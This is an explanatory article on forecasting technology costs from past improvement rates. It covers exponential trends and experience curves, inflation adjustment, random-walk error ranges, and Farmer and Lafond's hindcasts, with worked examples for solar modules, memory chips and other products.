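# Forecasting technology costs from historical improvement rates, and what aggregate cost measures hide

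## Cost per unit of service and the annual improvement rate

Technology cost forecasting means estimating a technology's future costs from its past costs. Engineers, investors and governments use it when they must commit money before they can know the outcome, such as when a country decides what kind of power plants to build. Forecasters usually gather a long series of past costs, calculate the average percentage by which the cost fell each year, and assume that it will keep falling at that rate.

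The procedure appeals to planners because technologies differ greatly in how fast they get cheaper, some keep up their pace for decades, and it is valuable to know early which ones will. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three sources of energy. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years and has ended up roughly where it was in 1890. Electricity from US nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive in the decades after the first commercial plant opened in 1956. Solar panels became about 2,330 times cheaper per watt of capacity between 1956 and 2013.

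### What forecasters count

Forecasters prefer to track the cost per unit of service, which is the cost of delivering a fixed amount of something useful, such as moving one ton one kilometre or supplying one kilowatt-hour of electricity. The price of a machine is easier to look up, but it can rise while the cost of the service falls. Suppose a new freighter costs twice as much as the old model but carries four times the cargo with the same crew. For each ton carried, the cost of the ship has halved and the cost of the crew has fallen to a quarter. A purchase price also leaves out fuel, repairs and the number of years the machine lasts.

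A unit of service can also be used to compare very different machines. Farmer and Lafond's favourable example is electricity, because a kilowatt-hour from a coal plant and one from a reactor can go on the same chart. Their unfavourable example is television sets, which improved so much that "one television" is hardly the same unit from one decade to the next. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) concede in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that no single number captures a technology's performance, since a computer, for example, has a speed, a storage capacity and a size as well as a price. They use the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because they can find it for many technologies.

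In practice, forecasters often use measures that fall short of the ideal. The solar figure above, for example, is the price of a module per watt of capacity. That is better than the price of "a solar panel", but it covers only one component. A household that wants solar electricity also has to pay for mounting, wiring and installation, and Farmer and Lafond note that these costs have not dropped as fast as the module's.

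### Taking out inflation

A dollar in 1956 bought far more than a dollar in 2013, so a series of prices as people actually paid them mixes two histories, that of the product and that of the currency. To separate them, forecasters restate every price in the money of one chosen year. The result is a real price:

real price = price paid × (general price index in the chosen year ÷ general price index in the year of payment)

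A fare that stays at $200 for ten years while prices in general rise by 30% has fallen by 23% in real terms.

Adjusting for inflation makes a large difference for solar modules. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956, which Farmer and Lafond convert to about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. Over those 57 years, the price fell by an average of 9.6% a year without the adjustment and 12.7% a year with it. Anyone who extended the lower rate would be forecasting US inflation as well as progress in solar manufacturing.

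### From a total fall to an annual rate

A hypothetical service costs $1.00 a unit in year 0 and $0.25 in year 20, both in real terms, a total fall of 75%. Each year's percentage fall applies to the previous year's smaller cost, so dividing 75 by 20 to get 3.75% a year understates the annual rate. A cost that fell by 3.75% a year would still be 47 cents after 20 years.

The correct method is to find the number that gives 0.25 when raised to the 20th power, which is 0.25^(1/20), or about 0.933. Each year's cost is about 93.3% of the previous year's, so the annual improvement rate, the average percentage by which the real cost falls each year, is about 6.7%. The cost halved twice in 20 years, so the halving time is ten years.

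| Year | Cost | Fall over the previous ten years | Logarithm of cost (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | – | 0 |
| 10 | $0.50 | 50 cents | −0.301 |
| 20 | $0.25 | 25 cents | −0.602 |
| 30 (extended) | $0.125 | 12.5 cents | −0.903 |
| 40 (extended) | $0.0625 | 6.25 cents | −1.204 |

This series falls by a constant percentage, but on an ordinary chart it drops steeply and then flattens, which could easily make a reader think progress was running out. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line that can be extended with a ruler. The scale gives equal heights to equal ratios, so the step from $1.00 to $0.50 takes up as much of the axis as the step from $0.50 to $0.25. As the last column of the table shows, each halving subtracts 0.301 from the logarithm.

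The same property makes forecast errors look small on logarithmic charts. On an axis that spans a thousandfold fall in cost, a forecast of half the actual cost misses by only a tenth of the chart's height, even though the buyer pays twice the predicted amount.

### The two methods

The exponential trend is the assumption that cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = C0·e^(−mt)

Here C0 is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, e is the constant 2.718..., and m sets how fast the cost falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln(cost) = ln(C0) − mt, which is the straight line again, with slope −m. For the invented service, m is 0.0693, slightly more than the 6.7% above, because m is a continuous rate of decline, while the annual improvement rate compares one year with the next. The annual rate is 1 − e^(−m), and the halving time is 0.693 divided by m. The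 difference between the two rates hardly matters for slow technologies but does for fast ones, as some of Farmer and Lafond's estimates of m show once converted.

| Product | m | Annual improvement rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 2% | 35 years |
| Polystyrene | 0.06 | 6% | 12 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 10% | 7 years |
| DRAM (computer memory chips) | 0.45 | 36% | 18 months |
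| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 57% | 10 months |

The experience curve replaces the calendar with a count of everything made so far. It is the assumption that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = C1·(cumulative production)^(−b)

C1 is the cost of the first unit, and b, the experience exponent, sets how strongly cost responds to cumulative production. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so cost always falls by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b), which is called the learning rate. The curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

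Calculating a learning rate requires data on cumulative production as well as cost. If the makers of the invented service had produced 1,000 units by year 0 and 16,000 by year 20, cumulative production would have doubled four times while cost halved twice, giving a b of 0.5 and a learning rate of 29%. If they had produced only 4,000 units by year 20, the same costs would imply a learning rate of 50%. Forecasting with an experience curve therefore also requires a forecast of production, whereas the exponential trend requires only a date. When cumulative production grows by a constant percentage each year, the two formulas give the same costs over time.

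The annual improvement rate and the learning rate, which is the fall in cost per doubling of cumulative capacity, are easy to confuse because people quote both for the same product. Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, an explainer by Max Roser, gives solar modules a learning rate of 20%, an average over many published studies. In its own data, the price fell from $106 a watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity grew from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts, or nearly 21 doublings. Those end points imply a fall of 12% a year and 24% per doubling. The page's footnote gives 19.3% per doubling because of an arithmetic error. Even for a much-studied product, then, the estimated learning rate depends somewhat on who fits the line and which points they use.

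### Where the methods came from

The experience curve is the older method, and it began in aircraft factories. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) traces the first reported observation to the commander of an Ohio air base in 1925. It reports that later studies of aircraft assembly found a pattern in which the fourth plane took 80% as much direct labour as the second. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) also finds that the idea was in use in military procurement at least a decade before anyone published it in a form that lasted.

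That publication came in 1936 from Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence and got a curve that became a straight line on logarithmic scales. He had little data by later standards, with fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in another. Wright reasoned that costs fell because workers grew more skilled, design changes interrupted them less often, machine setup time was spread over more aircraft, and better tooling let the plant hire less skilled labour. Mishina notes that these reasons match Adam Smith's account of the pin factory almost item for item. According to Thompson, Wright did not call the result a learning curve; that name came later, as did "experience curve" and "progress function". It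 is also called "Wright's law".

Wright's cost also differs slightly from the cost in most modern charts. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, from the US Government Accountability Office, credits Wright with the version that uses the average cost of all units so far. In its example, the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each, the first 20 cost $90 and the first 40 cost $81. To bring the average down to $90, the second ten units must have cost an average of $80 each. A learning rate therefore means little unless one knows which of these costs it refers to. *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry* (Asher, 1956), an early study for the RAND Corporation, examined whether the line is really straight.

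The exponential trend is popularly called Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but past a certain point so many chips are faulty that the cost per component rises again. The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He also projected that by 1970 a component would cost a tenth as much to make. That is a fall of 37% a year, very near the rate Farmer and Lafond later measured for memory chips.

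Moore had drawn the line through just five points, covering 1959 to 1964. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the forecast, says that in 1975 Moore judged the projection fulfilled and slowed the future pace to a doubling every two years. It also calls the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy, since chip makers came to treat the line as a schedule they had to meet. A chart of the trend would look the same whether or not the industry had worked to maintain it.

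Researchers then found roughly exponential improvement in hard drives, which depend on different physics from transistors, and later in products unrelated to computing. Economists and engineers now use the term "generalised Moore's law" for any constant yearly percentage fall in cost. Nagy and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including beer and offshore gas pipelines, and tested both laws on all of them. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and added a way to calculate error ranges for the forecasts.

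Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could get for their collection. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including crude oil, corn, refined cane sugar and nuclear electricity, because the costs of these technologies showed no statistically significant improvement. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it means the results cannot show that technologies in general get cheaper at a steady rate. Our World in Data says that most do not, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. The studies that *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviews most often use an S-shaped curve, in which performance climbs quickly and then levels off towards a limit. An exponential trend, which assumes a constant percentage improvement, has no such limit.

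### What a single rate leaves open

Farmer and Lafond argue that long-run trends in technology costs are consistent enough to forecast "with no direct information about the underlying technology-specific stories". They accept that every technology has its own reasons for getting cheaper or more expensive in a given year.

The labour needed to build a product can fall much faster than its price, as it did for the B-17 bomber in the Second World War. Mishina reports that Boeing's Seattle plant needed 142,837 hours of direct labour for each airframe in September 1941 and 21,357 in December 1944, a drop of 85%. Over roughly the same period, the price the government paid for the aircraft fell 40%, from $242,200 to $144,824. Materials made up most of the cost of an airplane, and the later bombers were also better. A forecaster using only the labour series would have greatly overestimated the fall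 in price, and the price series alone would not have shown that labour fell sharply while the rest of the cost barely changed.

The fall in the invented service's cost could also have several causes. Suppose that better machines cut the cost by 40 cents, cheaper fuel by 20, and a shift of traffic towards longer, cheaper hauls by the remaining 15. The annual improvement rate is 6.7% however the total reduction is divided among these causes. But the machines may well go on improving, while fuel can become expensive again, and the shift to long hauls ends once all the traffic has moved. When is it safe to extend the rate without knowing what made up the total?

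## Fitting an exponential trend and extending it

To extend a rate, a forecaster must estimate it and then judge how far off the forecast could be. Both steps depend on whether a cost that deviates from its trend tends to return to it.

### Three ways to estimate one rate

The simplest estimate of the rate uses only the first and last costs in the series. A regression on time uses every cost. It finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the logged costs, and the slope of that line is the rate. A forecaster can also average the year-to-year changes in log cost.

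Averaging the yearly log changes gives the same rate as calculating it from the first and last costs alone. Each cost in between appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. Farmer and Lafond, who estimate rates this way, point out that the estimate takes only two data points.

The estimated rate of decline depends on which years the forecaster has data for. Suppose a cost starts at $100 and falls by 5% a year for 12 years, except that a shortage in year 4 pushes it 40% above trend for that year only. The cost is $85.74 in year 3, $114.03 in year 4, $77.38 in year 5 and $54.04 in year 12.

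| Years in the series | End points, or mean yearly log change | Regression on time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 5.0% fall | 5.4% fall |
| 0 to 4 | 3.3% rise | 1.6% rise |
| 0 to 5 | 5.0% fall | 2.2% fall |
| 4 to 12 | 8.9% fall | 7.1% fall |
| 5 to 12 | 5.0% fall | 5.0% fall |

Starting in year 4 instead of year 5 raises the end-point estimate from 5.0% to 8.9% a year. Over another 20 years, the cost would fall from $54 to about $19 at the lower rate and to about $8 at the higher rate. Freight cost series that begin in 1974, just after the first oil shock, therefore need particular care.

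Regression reduces the error when the spike falls in the first or last year, but it is not always more accurate than the end-point method. In the series from year 0 to year 5, both end points are normal years, so the end-point method recovers the true 5%, while the regression gives 2.2%. The years furthest from the middle of the period have the most influence on a regression line, and the spike in year 4 is close to the end. Over the full 12 years, the spike is nearer the middle and changes the regression estimate by less than half a percentage point.

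The World Bank's *Methodologies*, a guide to its statistics, calls for calculating growth rates by regression wherever a series is long enough. For population and the labour force, the bank uses only the first and last values, and it warns that this ignores every value in between. A forecaster can calculate the rate both ways, with several starting and ending years. If the results differ widely, one or two unusual years probably account for much of the rate.

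Averaging ordinary percentage changes is worse than any of these. In the invented series, the cost rises by 33% in year 4 and falls by 32% in year 5. Those changes average to a slight rise, although the cost ends up about 10% lower than it was before them. Over the full 12 years, the ordinary average is a fall of 4.1% a year, which understates the decline. Averaging changes in the logarithm of cost avoids the problem because a doubling and a halving cancel exactly.

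### Fixed trend or random walk

The shortage in the example lasted one year, and then the cost returned to its old path. A forecaster with data only up to year 4 could not have known that it would. One way to proceed is to assume a fixed trend line, from which costs stray but to which they return:

log cost in year t = a + μt + that year's deviation

Here a is the starting level of the line, and μ is the drift, the average yearly change in log cost, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The other way is to assume a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

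log cost in year t = log cost in year t − 1 + μ + that year's shock

In a random walk, the cost does not tend to return to its earlier trend line after a shock. If a new safety rule permanently adds 40% to a product's cost, the next year's fall starts from the higher level. When the invented cost is $114 in year 4 and is known to drift down by 5% a year, a forecaster who assumes a fixed trend line expects about $77 in year 5, while one who assumes a random walk expects about $108.

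The two assumptions also give very different error ranges. If the fixed-line assumption is true and the forecaster knows exactly where the line runs, the only error in a 20-year forecast is the 20th year's deviation from it, which is no larger on average than next year's. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models*, a teaching page, explains that the ranges around such a line widen only because the forecaster has to estimate its slope and height. In a random walk, each year's shock is permanent, so the error in a 20-year forecast includes 20 of them.

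A forecaster who fits a fixed line to a random walk will be too confident, and the problem will be hard to see on a chart, because the line follows part of the random wandering as if it were a trend. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, examined random walks with no drift. On average, a regression on time appeared to explain about 44% of the variation, however long the series, and standard tests found trends far too often.

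The slope also looks much more precise than it is. *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) simulated random walks with average growth of 2.5% a period and shocks of about 5%, and fitted a line to 100 periods of each. The usual regression formula gave the slope a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, but the estimated slopes varied by 0.51 points across the simulations, about 12 times as much. The formula understates the error more in longer series, by a factor that grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the length.

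Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of treating data that return to a fixed line as a random walk. When Clements and Hendry did this with simulated data, the formula overstated the uncertainty of the growth rate about tenfold. They also tried both models on British national income from 1870 to 1993, forecasting 25, 50, 75 and 100 years ahead. The forecast ranges from the fixed line were generally too narrow, and those from the random walk were too wide. The fixed line gave more accurate forecasts at 75 and 100 years, and the random walk did at 25 and 50.

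Statistical tests can in principle distinguish the two, but they need long series, and records of technology costs are often only 15 or 20 years long. Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk mainly because it forecast better on average, especially a few years ahead. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) faced the same choice in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, when relating costs to cumulative production. For about half of their 51 technologies, a regression on the levels showed a standard warning sign of a spurious fit, so they too worked with yearly changes. The random walk is also the more cautious assumption for a cost forecast, because it allows that a setback may be permanent.

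### How the forecast error grows

The expected size of the error in a random-walk forecast follows from a short calculation. Let K be the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost around their average. Let τ be the number of years ahead and m the number of past yearly changes in the data. (In the earlier formula for the exponential trend, m stood for the rate of decline.)

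The log cost τ years from now will be today's log cost, plus τ times the true drift, plus the sum of τ future shocks. The forecaster does not know the true drift and uses the average of the past m changes in its place. The forecast is today's log cost plus τ times that estimate, so the error has two parts:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of τ future shocks

Each future shock has a variance of K². If the shocks are independent, their variances add, and the sum has a variance of τK². The estimated drift is an average of m changes, each with the same variance, so its own variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance of that mistake by τ² and gives K²τ²/m. Past shocks caused the mistake in the drift, and they are independent of future ones, so the two parts also add:

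variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

This agrees with the result that Farmer and Lafond derive and, after accounting for differences in notation, with the formula in Clements and Hendry. At short horizons, future shocks contribute more to the forecast variance than error in the estimated drift does. The two contribute equally when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, and drift error contributes more beyond that point. In a 20-year forecast from five past changes, drift error accounts for four-fifths of the variance.

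If a cost has a drift of −0.05 (a fall of about 5% a year), a volatility of 0.10 and 20 past annual changes, the expected log change over the next 20 years is 20 × −0.05 = −1. The median forecast is therefore e^(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The forecast variance is 0.01 × (20 + 400/20) = 0.4, so the standard deviation is 0.63. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, from −2.04 to +0.04 in logarithms, or from 13% to 104% of today's cost. Even after two decades of decline at 5% a year, there is about a 6% chance that the cost in 20 years will be no lower than it is today.

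A fixed trend line would hide most of this uncertainty. If costs followed the same random walk, 20 years of data would typically scatter around a fitted line with a standard deviation of about 0.12 in log terms. With that scatter, the usual regression formula gives a 90% range of about 27% to 50% of today's cost, centred on the same 37%. Anyone planning with that range would treat a flat cost as practically impossible.

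Even the wider range assumes that the volatility is known, but in practice it is also estimated from the same 20 changes. Student's t distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal distribution, accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate. Using it instead of the normal distribution widens the range to about 12% to 110%.

The mean forecast cost is higher than the median because the forecast is symmetric in logarithms, and a doubling adds more dollars than a halving takes away. In the example, the mean is e^(−1 + 0.4/2), about 45% of today's cost, while the median is 37%. A government budgeting for many such projects would want the mean. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median because it does not depend on the estimated variance. If the horizon is long enough, the model's mean forecast starts to rise even for a rapidly improving technology, because the variance due to uncertainty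 about the drift grows with the square of the horizon and eventually outweighs the expected decline.

### Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested whether real errors behave as the error formula predicts. They used hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only the data available at a past date and then compared with what followed. For each of their 53 technologies, they estimated the drift and volatility from only six consecutive years of costs, which give five yearly changes. They then forecast the cost in every later year on record, moved the six-year window forward by one year and repeated the exercise until the data ran out. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 made for no more than 20 years ahead.

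They chose a very short history of five changes to get as many tests as possible from short series. Long series still supplied a large share of the 8,212 forecasts. By their counting formula, the 79-year series for American milk accounts for 2,701 of them, about a third. They report that giving each technology equal weight did not qualitatively change the results.

The errors could not be pooled directly, because an error that is routine for one product can be exceptionally large for another. The cost of milk rarely moved more than a few percent away from its usual yearly change, so a 50% error after one year would be exceptionally large. The same error would be routine for DNA sequencing, which had a volatility of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each log error by the volatility estimated from its own six-year window and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. If all technologies follow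 random walks that differ only in drift and volatility, the rescaled errors should follow the same Student's t distribution for every product and horizon.

The 8,212 forecasts overlap, so they are not independent tests. A single bad year for solar panels affects every forecast whose window or horizon includes it. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated data sets with the same number of technologies, series lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real data. They ran the same hindcasts on each one and checked whether the real errors fell within the spread of the simulated ones.

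The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, which means that shocks in neighbouring years resemble each other. For example, a cost that rises unexpectedly one year tends to rise again the next. Some of the autocorrelation may come from averaging costs over each calendar year, which can create this pattern even when the underlying shocks are independent.

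To correct for it, they assumed that a fraction θ of each year's new shock is repeated in the following year. With a θ of 0.63, the value that best matched the errors, a new shock of 10% eventually moves the cost by about 16%. Lafond and colleagues approximate the effect on the forecast by multiplying the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63.

The size of this correction is the least secure part of the model. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from the individual cost series, the average was only about 0.25. With that value, between 0.1% and 1.1% of the simulated data sets fitted the predicted distribution as badly as the real one did, depending on how they measured the fit, compared with 16% to 21% when θ was 0.63. But they had picked 0.63 because it made the predicted errors large enough, so it was partly guaranteed to match the average size of the real errors. It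 is more impressive that this one value worked at nearly every horizon from one year to 20. Using 0.63 may also compensate for other faults in the model, and they say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

In the worked case, the full correction widens the 90% range from 13%–104% to 9%–151% of today's cost. It also doubles the chance that the cost will be no lower in 20 years, to about 12%.

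However, that case is more volatile than most technologies with the same rate of improvement. Across the 53 technologies, volatility tended to be higher where costs fell faster, and the fitted line gives a volatility of about 0.06 for a drift of 5%. Polystyrene, with a drift of 6% and a volatility of 0.09, is closer to the worked case. With a volatility of 0.06 and the same correction, the range narrows to about 16%–86%, and the chance of no fall drops to between 2% and 3%. How confident a forecaster can be that a long decline will continue therefore depends heavily on how smooth it was.

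### Solar modules as an example

Farmer and Lafond applied the corrected model to solar modules, using 33 yearly changes with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Module prices had deviated far from their trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimated volatility and widened the forecast. Despite the long record of rapid improvement, they estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. The median forecast implies about $0.30 a watt for 2023, and modules actually cost about $0.26, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026).

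The same calculation can give the odds that one technology will undercut another. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and does not get cheaper on average. With solar costs falling 10% a year, closing that threefold gap takes 11 years, so the odds are even in 2024. That date is the same however volatile the competitor's cost is, but the volatility affects how quickly the odds change before and after it, because a volatile cost could rise or fall a lot in the meantime.

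### Breaks in the trend

A random walk allows for unlucky years, but it assumes that the drift stays the same. Sometimes the drift changes, which statisticians call a structural break. The cost of building coal plants, for example, fell for much of the twentieth century and then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond saw several clear breaks in their data and did not model them. They kept the forecasts that the breaks had made inaccurate, so the value of 0.63 was fitted partly to those errors. The corrected ranges therefore include some allowance for changes of trend.

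Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the history from four yearly changes to 16, roughly as they would if each technology had a constant drift. If drifts changed often, older data would make forecasts worse, and short histories would do best. Fewer than a third of the technologies had series long enough for histories beyond 16 changes, so this is weaker evidence about trends that last for many decades. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also showed signs of a bias towards optimism, with costs falling slightly less than predicted.

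Leaving out the 13 technologies without significant improvement may have made the results look better than they should. Farmer and Lafond tested for improvement using each complete series, which a forecaster partway through the period could not have done. A technology that improved at first and then stalled for long enough would have failed the test, and its forecast errors would have been excluded.

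The allowance for breaks is also only an average over the technologies that remained, so it suits a forecaster who knows only a product's past costs. A forecaster who knows that half of the past decline came from cheaper fuel, or that a subsidy expires next year, has a specific reason to expect a break, but can't tell from the pooled errors how much wider the range should be.

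## Experience curves and how they differ from time trends

An experience curve relates cost to cumulative production instead of to time. Whether this changes the forecast depends mainly on how steadily production grows.

### Fitting the curve

The traditional way to fit an experience curve is to regress log cost on log cumulative production, which gives a slope of −b. As with a time trend, the slope looks too precise if costs follow a random walk, so Lafond and colleagues work with yearly changes:

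change in log cost = −b × change in log cumulative production + that year's shock

The equation has no constant term, so it predicts no fall in cost in a year with no production. Fitting it by least squares amounts to calculating a separate b for each year and averaging them, weighting each year by the square of its growth in cumulative production. A year of 20% growth counts four times as much as a year of 10% growth.

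### Output before the data begin

Production records rarely go back to the first unit. A forecaster who adds up only the recorded output starts the count too low, so cumulative production appears to double more often than it did, and the estimated learning rate is too low.

Lafond and colleagues estimate production from before the records began by assuming that it had always grown at the average rate in the data. If output in the first recorded year was Q and the growth rate was g, output in the earlier years was Q/(1 + g), Q/(1 + g)² and so on, which adds up to Q/g.

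Suppose records begin when output is 100 units a year, and over the next 20 years output grows by 5% a year while the cost halves. Cumulative recorded output rises from 100 units at the end of the first year to about 3,570, or 5.2 doublings, which implies a learning rate of 13%. Correcting for production before the records began adds 2,000 units to both totals. Cumulative output now rises from 2,100 to about 5,570, or 1.4 doublings, which implies a learning rate of 39%.

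The correction for early output matters little for a product that grew quickly from almost nothing. It is less than one megawatt for solar modules but very large for American milk, whose output grew by less than 1% a year. Using a measure of milk performance in place of cost, Lafond and colleagues estimate an exponent b of 2.6, which implies a learning rate of 83%. At that pace of growth, cumulative production takes roughly a century to double, so their 78 years of data do not include one doubling. They acknowledge that their way of estimating early output is largely untested.

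### Company, national or world production

The forecaster also has to decide whose production to count. In the following invented example, a product's cost halves over ten years. One company, its country and the world have different production histories over that time.

| Production counted | Cumulative units, start to end | Doublings | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 100 to 3,200 | 5 | 13% |
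| Country | 2,000 to 16,000 | 3 | 21% |
| World | 10,000 to 40,000 | 2 | 29% |

A company's own cumulative production makes sense as the measure of experience if its know-how stays inside its factories, but the world total makes more sense if every manufacturer can buy the same machines and copy the same designs. Most products are probably between these two cases.

The choice of cumulative total changes the forecast as well as the learning rate. If the company makes another 16,000 units while everyone else stops, the company curve predicts a 30% fall in cost, the national curve 21% and the world curve 15%. Forecasters can also easily mix up the totals. A government that takes the world learning rate of 29% from a published study and applies it to a doubling of national production would expect a 29% fall, almost twice the 15% that the world curve predicts.

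Lafond and colleagues estimate a learning rate of 23% for solar modules, while a 2013 review they cite found an average of 20.2%. They attribute the spread among solar studies mostly to differences in data sources, places, periods and measures of experience. Their figure also differs because they used yearly changes and corrected for early output.

### Sahal's equivalence

Suppose that cost falls at a continuous rate m and cumulative production grows at a continuous rate g:

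cost = C0·e^(−mt)

cumulative production = Q0·e^(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(cumulative production ÷ Q0) ÷ g. Putting this into the first gives:

cost = C0·(cumulative production ÷ Q0)^(−m/g)

This is an experience curve with b = m/g. Lafond and colleagues credit Devendra Sahal with pointing this out in 1979. When both trends are steady, an exponential trend and an experience curve fit the data equally well, and they give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at the same rate. Both would fit just as well if cheaper fuel caused the entire decline.

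Annual production rarely grows steadily, but cumulative production usually does, because one year's output is a small part of the total. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 26 percentage points for annual production and only 4 for cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximation in which the volatility of cumulative production equals the volatility of annual production times the square root of tanh(g/2), where g is the growth rate of production and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. At 10% growth, cumulative production is about 22% as volatile as annual production.

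Their estimates for individual products show how well b = m/g holds in practice.

| Product | m | g | Learning rate from m/g | Learning rate from regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 23% | 23% |
| DRAM | 0.446 | 0.634 | 39% | 38% |
| Ethylene | 0.060 | 0.114 | 31% | 31% |
| Polystyrene | 0.061 | 0.214 | 18% | 11% |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 7% | 5% |

The two estimates nearly agree for solar modules, memory chips and ethylene, but differ for polystyrene and wind turbines, whose cumulative production grew very unevenly. The regression gives most weight to the years of fastest growth, when these two products' costs fell less than the average relationship would suggest.

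### When production growth changes

If a cost has fallen at 5% a year while cumulative production grew at 10%, both as continuous rates, the exponent b is 0.5 and the learning rate is 29%. If cumulative production then grows at only 3% a year, the experience curve predicts a cost of e^(−0.5 × 0.03 × 20), or 74% of today's, after 20 years. The time trend doesn't depend on production, so it still predicts 37%.

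When cumulative production grows by 10% a year, annual output is about a tenth of the running total. A drop in that growth rate to 3% would be a severe slump, because annual output would have to fall by about 70%. The table compares this slump with other paths.

| What happens to production | Cumulative production after 20 years (today = 1) | Cost by experience curve | Cost by time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
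| Cumulative total grows 15% a year | 20.1 | 22% | 37% |
| Cumulative total grows 10% a year | 7.4 | 37% | 37% |
| Annual output stays at today's level | 3.0 | 58% | 37% |
| Cumulative total grows 3% a year | 1.8 | 74% | 37% |
| Production stops | 1.0 | 100% | 37% |

An experience curve predicts a cost only for a given production path. Errors in forecasting demand matter most for technologies with the highest estimated learning rates. If cumulative production turns out to be half of what the forecaster assumed, the cost will be 41% higher than predicted with a learning rate of 29%, 25% higher with a rate of 20%, and only 5% higher with a rate of 5%.

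Uncertain demand also widens the error range. Suppose the cost in this example has a volatility of 0.10 and a record of 20 yearly changes. If production is certain to keep growing at 10%, the 90% range after 20 years is 13%–104% of today's cost, the same as for a random walk with the same drift. If the future growth rate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the range widens to roughly 11%–119%.

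For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at a continuous rate of 32% a year, which multiplies it about 24 times in a decade. They noted that most expert projections showed a slowdown, because solar power is intermittent and storage was a problem. With their b of 0.38, ten years of growth at 32% would cut the cost to 30% of its starting level, while growth at half that rate would cut it only to 54%.

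Because an experience curve predicts costs from cumulative production, it is useful to anyone who can influence production. A government deciding how many wind farms to subsidize can compare the costs it predicts for a large programme and a small one, whereas a time trend predicts the same costs for both. But the comparison is valid only if higher production causes costs to fall.

### Error ranges for experience curves

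Lafond and colleagues worked out how large the errors should be when the forecaster knows future production but has to estimate b. Let K be the volatility of the yearly shocks to log cost, τ the number of years ahead, F the total growth in log cumulative production over those years, and S the sum of the squares of its past yearly growth:

variance of the error = K²(τ + F²/S)

As with the time trend, the first term comes from τ future shocks. The second comes from the error in the estimate of b, which has variance K²/S and is multiplied by F in the forecast. If production keeps growing at the same constant rate as in the past, F²/S equals τ² divided by the number of past yearly changes, and the formula is the same as for a time trend.

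In the slump, with 20 past changes and a volatility of 0.10, F is 0.6 and S is 0.2. The second term is only 1.8, compared with 20 if growth had stayed at 10%, because b affects the forecast less when there is less new production. The 90% range runs from 34% to 160% of today's cost, and the cost has about a one-in-four chance of being higher than it is now.

The formula also shows that uneven past growth makes forecasts more accurate, provided that the experience curve is the right model. If production has grown by 10% every year, the data contain no evidence of how cost changes at any other growth rate. Booms and slumps increase S and make the estimate of b more precise. Most products in the data had no such variation.

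### The hindcasts

To test the method, Lafond and colleagues started with the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond had used. They dropped DNA sequencing because they had no production data for it, and electric ranges because production did not grow on average, which would have made the formula for early output divide by zero. Many of the remaining 51 were chemicals from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group collection. Lafond and colleagues then ran the same kind of hindcasts as Farmer and Lafond and compared the results with those of the time trend.

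The experience-curve forecasts used the production that actually followed, which no real forecaster could have known. Even so, they were only slightly more accurate than the time-trend forecasts, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. A forecaster who also had to predict production could easily lose such a small advantage.

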